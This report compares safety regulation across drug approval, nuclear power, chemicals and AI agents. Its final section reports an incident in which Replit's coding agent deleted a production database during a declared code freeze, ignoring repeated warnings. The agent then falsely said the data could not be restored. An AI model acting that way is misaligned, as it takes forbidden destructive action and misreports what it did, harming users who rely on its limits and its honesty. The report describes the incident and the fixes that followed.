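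Having fewer drugs harms patients only if some of the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman compared the benefits patients lost from good drugs with the money they saved on bad ones, and estimated that the law left them worse off by the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on medicines. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), which is sympathetic to Peltzman, also reports that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs.

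FDA officials attacked the study at Senate hearings, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same economics journal. Peltzman judged a drug's value largely by whether doctors kept prescribing it, which is a serious problem because doctors can go on prescribing a drug that doesn't work. Expert panels reviewed the medicines that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's article also left out the law's effect on safety, so it cannot show whether stricter trials prevented another disaster.

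The law restrained drug companies more than concern for their reputations did. A later Cato Institute article reports that companies, often selling the same drugs, made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America than in the United States, where the FDA checked what they told doctors.

### Who wanted faster approval?

By the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached Europeans before Americans. Drug companies had reason to want faster reviews. A patent runs for a fixed time, so a company loses a month of patent-protected sales for each month it waits, and a rival may reach the market first.

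In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer argued that they might die before the FDA finished reviewing new drugs. This criticism threatened the FDA's moral reputation and, in Carpenter's view, influenced the agency far more than complaints about the drug lag. The FDA let some patients with no other treatment take experimental drugs. It also approved some medicines on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, before anyone knew whether they helped patients live longer.

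A dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy one would not, and this would be true even if only one company made medicines. Competition between firms also creates pressure to hurry, even when patients already have good treatments. Pressure from patients and pressure from competition are hard to separate in practice, because drug companies have helped to fund patient groups. The Asterisk review gives the example of Exondys, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled staff and approved it despite limited evidence that it helped. Patients and their families had campaigned for approval, which the manufacturer also wanted.

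### Deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to finish most reviews within a set time, which soon became ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that might be an important advance. The FDA could still reject a drug or ask for more evidence at the deadline. But Congress had to renew the fees every five years, so the FDA could have lost the money that paid its reviewers if it kept missing its targets.

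*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. Approvals had become concentrated in those weeks. In the original analysis, the odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for others, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

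Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, and the data were consistent with anything from 1.3 to almost 28 times the odds. FDA staff also disputed the analysis. Drugs with troubling data may take longest to review, in which case their approvals would cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is still hard to tell a hurried review from a difficult one.

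In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter traces the problem to laws that tried to balance safety with speed, and doesn't put all the blame on greedy companies or incompetent officials. The deadlines put pressure on the regulator. They applied to every company, so no firm gained an advantage by cutting its own tests.

The fees also brought benefits. The FDA's workforce more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and the agency became one of the fastest drug regulators in the world. Slow approval can also lead to deaths. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA told the vaccine companies early what evidence it would need, and reviewers worked around the clock.

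### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month priority review. Doctors hoped it would cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. Celebrex, a rival drug of the same type, had reached the market a few months earlier, and both companies advertised heavily. Millions of people took Vioxx, including many who had little risk of stomach bleeding and could have taken an older, cheaper painkiller.

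In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. This explanation allowed Merck to keep selling Vioxx while the question was open. In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers recommended telling doctors about the heart attacks. The FDA could not simply order new wording, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label did not change until April 2002.

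Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Vioxx harmed far more Americans than Elixir Sulfanilamide did, but the harm was less visible. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether the drug had caused it. Only a comparison of large groups could show that Vioxx raised the risk. The withdrawal, rather than the deaths, drew public attention to the failure. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

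Congress responded in September 2007, three years after the withdrawal. A new law let the FDA order changes to a drug's label, require companies to study a drug after approval, and restrict how doctors used risky drugs. It also required the FDA to build a system that would search health records for side effects instead of waiting for doctors to report them. Congress had to pass the law that year anyway to renew the user fees, and it kept the review deadlines. The failure therefore led to more checks after approval without slowing approval itself.

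### Companies that learn and then forget

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that drug companies become more careful after a serious error, but only temporarily. After an error such as one that forces it to withdraw a drug, a company pays more attention to safety and makes fewer serious errors. Over time, managers turn back to other goals, especially developing new products. The risk of another serious error then rises, and the next one starts the cycle again.

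Success alone is enough to cause this erosion inside a company, because several years without an error make further precautions look less urgent. Competition probably speeds it up by giving managers a reason to move people and money to new products. A legal requirement is harder to forget, since even a manager who has never heard of Elixir Sulfanilamide has to test a new drug for toxicity or the FDA will reject the application. This is one reason approval systems appeal to people who want to license AI, as *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes.

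### Faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher that would cut the review of selected drugs from about ten or twelve months to one or two. Instead of passing the application from one office to another, a team of specialists would study much of the material in advance and then meet to decide. The agency said it would choose drugs that served national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis, meeting a serious unmet need or moving production to the United States. It later added lowering prices to the list. It issued the first nine vouchers in October. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, rivals in weight-loss drugs, received vouchers in November, when both agreed with the Trump administration to cut prices.

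These grounds for faster review differ from those of the AIDS campaigners. A factory in Ohio or a lower price may be good for the country, but neither makes a drug's risks easier to assess in two months. Unlike the 1992 deadlines, the voucher also gives one company a head start over competitors whose drugs go through ordinary review.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough to show that a drug worked. Since 1962 the agency had usually asked for two, so that a lucky result in one would not put a useless drug on the market. Congress had allowed exceptions in 1997, and the FDA had already approved many recent drugs on a single trial. Its leaders argued that scientists now understand better how drugs act in the body, that one well-designed trial can be more informative than two poor ones, and that a second trial takes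 time and money.

Both changes responded to the harm caused by waiting for new drugs, which Peltzman had tried to measure half a century earlier, and neither followed a visible failure of the old rules. A second trial also makes rare side effects easier to notice because it includes more patients. Without it, the FDA will depend more on the post-approval monitoring that Congress strengthened after Vioxx, despite losing an estimated 15% of its staff in 2025.

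## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Private companies in the United States have always needed a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor. Airlines and drug companies operated for years before Congress regulated them, but nuclear power came out of a government weapons programme, and the government set its conditions before it allowed companies to take part. Accidents therefore cannot explain why reactor licensing exists, but they help more in explaining why the owners of American reactors later began to inspect one another.

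### Licensing before the first accident

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved nuclear technology for the government, kept most technical data secret and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the programme. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the 1954 decision to admit private companies mostly to national prestige. Officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race".

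Under the 1954 act, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and, once the AEC had checked the finished plant, a licence to operate it. Companies had little reason to fight this because none of them had an unlicensed business to protect, and they relied on the government for fuel, research and data.

The same act directed the AEC to promote nuclear power, which could conflict with making it safe. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers lacked enough information to be sure it could run there safely. But the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was under pressure from Congress to show progress and had already said he would attend the groundbreaking. The AEC issued the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the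 group answered the safety questions before it started the reactor. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

Companies also wanted protection from the cost of a disaster. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a bad accident could cost far more. General Electric told Congress that without further insurance it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined private and government cover. Nobody knew how to estimate the possible damage, and Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily.

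Walker and Wellock judge that the act's main purpose was to promote the industry. The act also improved safety review, because Anderson, angry about the Detroit permit, added three reforms. It gave the AEC's panel of outside safety advisers a basis in law, and it required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications and to hold public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them to get the insurance. The reforms had already been proposed, and they became law without an accident because they were attached to a bill that the industry wanted.

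### General Electric against Westinghouse

Utilities were slow to buy reactors until 1963, when General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. GE expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse responded with similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967, helped by public concern about air pollution from coal.

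The new reactors were also much larger. The industry had experience running plants of about 200 megawatts or less, but many of the new ones were to produce 800 to 1,100. Before the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant started up, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger ones.

This rivalry gave the AEC too much work, which strained its safety reviews. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, so each employee had four to five times as much work. The average construction permit review grew from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities complained bitterly, and one executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

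The larger designs also raised an unsolved problem. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and it can melt if the cooling water escapes. Engineers trusted the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold the radioactive material if the fuel melted in a small plant. Larger reactors produced more heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the shells in proportion. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that molten fuel could break through the containment building if the emergency cooling system failed.

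The AEC nevertheless moved money from emergency cooling research to fast breeder reactors. When researchers finally tested emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971, on a model core nine inches long, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had caused the leak. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to withhold the result, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because the news could delay licences.

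The AEC also resisted controls on the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, because coal plants faced no such controls and the added controls would have made nuclear power less competitive. Congress eventually passed a law that covered most coal plants too.

These disputes destroyed much of the public's trust in the AEC. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry. Critics had compared the AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry had complaints too, and President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly to speed up licensing after the 1973 oil embargo.

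### The accident

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the control panel did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators misread it. They reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Researchers who studied the local population over two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. But at the time, officials contradicted one another about the danger, and the NRC's chairman feared for several days that a hydrogen bubble might explode inside the reactor. About 144,000 people left the area.

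Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power, though, and they found the fault in time. Nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The airlines had failed in the same way before the 1974 crash near Dulles Airport.

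The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for several months. It then required better training and control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, set up an office to study incidents, and made utilities plan how to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a plant.

### Why one company's accident threatened all of them

The utilities also acted on their own. Their leaders later told the NRC that by April and May 1979 many of them saw the need for a body to help them keep each other focused on safety. In October a presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and in December the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

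If one utility had a meltdown, the NRC could order expensive changes at plants that another utility ran perfectly, banks could charge that utility more for loans, and voters could demand that the state close its plants. Joseph Rees, who published a book about INPO in 1994, called the utilities "hostages of each other". The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the industry's support for INPO to its recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

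A 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act also required the owners of every reactor to contribute if an accident cost more than the damaged plant's private insurance would pay. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total cover the act required at about $660 million. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry created INPO. But in 1979 each owner's contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of a long shutdown. Fear of what regulators and the public might do was probably a more important reason for creating INPO.

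Utilities could also cooperate more easily than General Electric and Westinghouse could have. Most utilities had a local monopoly and charged prices set by state officials, so a utility in Georgia could tell one in Ohio how to avoid an accident without losing customers to it.

### How INPO works

INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant. In 1991 the visits took place about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The teams look for performance above the legal minimum. INPO tells a plant what it should achieve and leaves the method to the owner. It also collects data between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) says companies can now compare their reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

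INPO has no legal power over its members, but one source of pressure on them is their peers. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive whose plant ranks last has to face others who could suffer if that plant had an accident.

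Insurance adds to the pressure. INPO gives its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement electricity. Devanney believes a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO also circulates warnings. In February 1990 it alerted utilities to badly adjusted relief valves, which could have disabled a safety system. The NRC had been preparing a public notice about the same problem but decided not to issue it. GAO found about 12 such cases in two years and objected that the public lost information, because INPO's reports are confidential. INPO replied that plant staff would be less candid and companies would focus on defending themselves if outsiders could read the reports. Pilots had a similar reason to report their mistakes to NASA instead of the FAA.

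INPO's confidentiality is less worrying because the NRC also inspects plants. The NRC's inspectors at each site must read INPO's reports, although they may not keep copies or base enforcement on them. Utilities must also report serious safety problems to the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. An executive who ignores INPO therefore risks a shutdown order as well as embarrassment.

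Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the late 2000s. Industry leaders interviewed for the article credit INPO with much of the improvement and think chief executives' involvement matters more than penalties. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, although a plant that keeps breaking down can't run 90% of the time. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

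### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without a comparable regulator behind it. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members, eventually about 180 companies, to take part.

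The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own target, and King and Lenox point out that it could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, and nobody from outside checked the reports. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for breaking the rules.

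To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals. A pound of the most dangerous chemicals, such as arsenic, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution one would expect from a plant of that size in that branch of the industry:

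relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive result meant that a plant was dirtier than others like it.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. A stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference.

Yet the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could have pointed to its own lower emissions and credited Responsible Care in good faith, although non-members were improving too.

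King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to improve their reputation and then made little effort. They acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would have made members look dirtier, and that the study covered pollution but not accidents. Their statistical models also explained only a small part of the differences in improvement.

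They expect self-regulation to need penalties and an informed outsider to check compliance. The NRC filled that outside role for INPO, but INPO also had fewer members and less competition between them, so two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. The chemical industry seems to have reached a similar conclusion. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and begun a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credits the study with helping to improve the programme.

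Oil companies considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. A presidential commission urged them to police themselves, and its report's chapter on the subject is titled "Safety is not proprietary". The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes the idea as intriguing but identifies two obstacles that regulated utilities had largely avoided. Oil companies that acted together could face antitrust complaints, and they had trade secrets to protect from one another.

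### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test for which the operators had turned off safety systems. The reactor had no containment building, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help. The Option Space, a blog that compares such cases, credits the speed largely to the IAEA, which had technical experts, could draft treaties and already had the Soviet Union as a member.

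The two conventions dealt with what governments should do after an accident and did not make any reactor safer. Such measures were easy to agree on and would have been useful to everyone that spring. Measures to prevent accidents took longer. Plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on INPO, in 1989, and governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, under which they mainly review reports on each other's plants.

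In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan.

The IAEA existed at the time of both accidents, so a missing institution does not explain why the response to Fukushima differed from the response to Chernobyl. Chernobyl had revealed that no treaty required governments to warn their neighbours, but such a treaty existed by 2011. Fewer countries also suffered directly from Fukushima, because most of its fallout landed in the Pacific. The obvious next step was a binding standard for reactor design, which could have forced owners to rebuild old plants. Switzerland later proposed such a standard, but governments settled in 2015 for a declaration without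 legal force.

Countries with reactors can also dismiss a foreign accident as irrelevant to their own plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes "we don't build our reactors that way" as a common response. American supporters of nuclear power said much the same about Chernobyl, with some reason, since American plants had containment buildings.

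### Selling reactors into competitive markets

For decades, state regulators had set electricity prices at a level that let utilities recover their costs, so a badly run reactor did its owner limited financial harm. From the late 1990s, many states opened their markets to competition, and utilities sold nearly half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at the market price. The NRC was concerned enough to commission Bier, Joosten and colleagues to study how the change might affect safety.

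*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) estimates the effect of the sales by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that stayed under price regulation. If better equipment had improved safety everywhere, a simple before-and-after comparison of the sold reactors would have wrongly attributed that improvement to competition. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the regulated ones, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of two, because the other two shutdowns would probably have been avoided without it.

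The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions than one would otherwise expect, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman also cites Davis and Wolfram, who found that the reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total.

Hausman explains both results by the cost of a shutdown. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is idle. Good maintenance prevents both accidents and idle days. This depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold if the rules became weaker or a plant was about to close for good. The law also limits what an owner pays after a catastrophe, so the market alone gives owners too little reason to prevent one.

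The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Serious problems are so rare that the estimates are imprecise, and nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. But even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that competition made reactors less safe.

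The cost of a shutdown can also tempt an owner to put off an inspection. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant to shut down and check for cracks, but agreed to let it run until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the company money.

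### Did Three Mile Island cause the industry's decline?

Many accounts treat the accident as the end of American nuclear construction. Claims Journal, for instance, says it halted nuclear development. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and the NRC did not approve construction of another until 2012. After the accident, one poll found for the first time that more people opposed new reactors than supported them.

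The accident is unlikely to fully explain the decline of nuclear power, because utilities placed their last orders in 1978, the year before it happened. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), from a think tank that favours free markets, dates the boom to 1963–1972 and the retreat to 1973 onwards. Electricity use grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind, and long delays made the unfinished ones more expensive.

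The accident also did not stop the reactors that were already well under way. The NRC resumed full-power licensing in August 1980. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

The accident probably made a recovery less likely. New safety requirements raised the cost of plants under construction, and the evacuation rule gave opponents a new way to obstruct them. New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service. Chernobyl then added to the opposition. But the industry was already in trouble before the accident, as it had stopped receiving orders in 1978.

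The executives who founded INPO in 1979 cooperated without needing to settle this question because they believed another accident could put them out of business.

### Faster licensing since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, with the goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. No accident prompted the order. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a Washington research group, describes the result as a sweeping revision of licensing intended to make the NRC faster, more efficient and more consistent. Trump also told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, which revives part of the conflict that Congress tried to remove in 1974.

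The order gave demand for AI computing as one of several reasons. It listed AI, quantum computing and manufacturing as industries that need a lot of electricity, and it also cited the need to reduce dependence on rival countries, much as officials had in the 1950s. A second order issued the same day called for advanced reactors to power AI data centres at Energy Department sites. AI companies' need for electricity had already revived interest in old reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from it so that its owner could restart it.

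The effect of faster licensing on reactor safety depends on what the NRC leaves out of its reviews. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Reviewers may have caught faults in that time, or the companies that accepted long reviews may have been more careful to begin with. State governments that intervened in the process caused some of the delay, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their participation was associated with a wait about 9% longer.

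INPO could also be affected, because its members know that the NRC can close a plant that ignores INPO's advice. Unlike the utilities of 1979, the companies now designing reactors compete for the same customers. One of them, TerraPower, has joined INPO. It is the first advanced reactor developer to do so, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

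## Coding assistants and other AI agents in commercial use

Companies that sell AI agents compete for customers from the start, unlike the nuclear utilities that founded INPO. Competition should improve safety most when the person an agent harms is a paying customer, who can complain in public and switch to a rival.

### The Replit deletion

Replit is an American company whose agent builds and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted the production database, which holds an app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles, and Lemkin had given the agent eleven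 warnings in capital letters.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, which he recovered manually, according to Fortune (2025). The lasting damage was therefore small, but Lemkin had described the deletion on X and the story spread quickly. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025).

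Masad also announced that Replit would give each app separate databases for development and live data, and that by default the agent could reach only the development database. Customers would get an easier way to restore an earlier version, and a planning mode in which they could discuss changes without the agent making any. The agent would get access to Replit's documentation so that it could describe the recovery options correctly.

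Separating the databases matters most because it works even when the agent disobeys, whereas Lemkin's warnings were only instructions.

The other changes left some of Lemkin's complaints unanswered. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. It also wanted a full record of the agent's actions and wanted experienced developers to review new code before it went live. Still, it called the changes a great start. Matthew Flug, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, saw the incident as a stark warning but did not expect it to stop people from using coding agents.

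### Why the app had only one database

Professional developers routinely keep test data separate from live data. In its announcement of the new system (reproduced by PulseAugur), Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both, which made it hard to test updates safely.

A single database was simpler. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to add a birthday field to a customer form. With one database, the agent makes the change once. With two, it adds the field to the development database, and somebody must later add it to the live one without copying over test records or damaging real customer records. Professional developers know how to do this, but many of Replit's customers do not.

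Replit therefore had to automate the work. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes software that compares the structure of the two databases when a customer publishes an app and writes the instructions for updating the live one. Replit can first try those instructions on a temporary copy, and the customer can preview the change before approving it.

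Customers had noticed the danger before Lemkin's loss. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a discussion on Replit's user forum, one customer reported that a user who signed up in the test version of an app appeared in the live database. By January 2025 others were asking how to keep test and live data separate, and one had done so by using another supplier's database. Another wrote that the agent's direct changes to the database were frightening.

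The deletion therefore explains when Replit made the change better than it explains where the idea came from. Replit started rolling out separate databases within days, which suggests that some of the work may already have been under way. The company had a commercial reason to keep a single database because it was easier to use, but the famous failure gave it a stronger commercial reason to switch. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company called the new feature essential for building trust.

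Completing the rollout took much longer. The feature began as a beta, and some older apps kept using a development database that had originally belonged to a different app. Replit kept the feature and continued to extend it, setting 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion, as the date for shutting down those older shared databases.

It is harder to know whether agents now delete less data. Abraham and colleagues explain that incident counts are a poor guide to risk unless one also knows how much people use the technology and what share of failures they report. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions and also has records of miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. There is no comparable public record of coding agents' deletions and hours of use.

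### A shared standard for connecting agents

The damage an agent can do also depends on which other software it can reach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of actions, such as reading a calendar or adding a meeting to it.

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), had no rules for authentication (checking who is making a request) or authorisation (deciding what they may do). It left developers to agree on their own methods while the designers considered adding rules. This mattered little at first because most servers ran on the user's own computer. But Anthropic had promised at the launch that it would soon provide tools for remote servers, which a whole organisation could use over the internet and strangers could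 try to use too.

Users raised the problem almost at once. In *Authentication*, a discussion on GitHub, one asked what Anthropic was planning. A project member replied that the team had thought about the subject, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". They were reviewing a concrete proposal by December, and the project's to-do list, *Improvements for remote MCP*, included authorisation.

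The second version, Model Context Protocol (2025), added an authorisation framework on 26 March 2025, four months after the launch. The framework is based on OAuth, an established system that lets one program use a person's account on another without receiving the password. For an agent to manage someone's work calendar, for example, the agent's app sends that person to the calendar's usual sign-in page, where they log in and approve certain kinds of access. The app then receives a token, a temporary pass that it sends to the MCP server with each request.

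Accidents seem to have played little part in the push for MCP authentication rules. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, written by employees of Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, attributes the need for authentication to the move from local to remote servers and mentions no incident. AWS helped write the rules and had a commercial interest in them because it wanted customers to run MCP servers on its computers. Auth0, which sells login services, offered its help in the GitHub discussion. Like the airlines that wanted federal licensing in the 1920s, these companies needed common rules before they could sell more of their product.

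The designers have kept tightening the rules. The June 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), required apps to state which server a token is for. AWS gives the example of a user who connects by mistake to Examp1e.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. The impostor may receive a token but can't use it to enter the user's account at the real Example.com. A July 2026 revision made apps check which login service had answered them. The Agentic AI Foundation says this prevents attackers from making an app confuse one service with another.

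The Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, now maintains MCP. Anthropic donated the protocol about a year after its launch, when it had more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Rivals could agree on the protocol fairly easily because each gains when its agents can connect to more services.

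### Do the servers follow the rules?

Writing a rule into a standard does not make anyone use it, and MCP leaves authorisation optional, as the Model Context Protocol specification states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for remote servers and found 7,973 that were live:

| How the server checks who is calling | Servers | Share |
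|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 3,233 | 41% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29% |

The researchers checked a random sample of the unprotected servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to hold sensitive data, so 41% overstates the danger. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who could connect to it look up more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

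Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. In 115 of the servers, the flaws involved dynamic registration, which lets an app register with a new server automatically. MCP's designers had adopted this feature so that users could connect an agent to a new service without special setup.

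The 119 servers are not typical of all remote servers. The researchers could test only those that supported dynamic registration and let outsiders in, and they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which may be safer. MCP's designers had also begun to move away from dynamic registration in November 2025, when they named another method as preferred.

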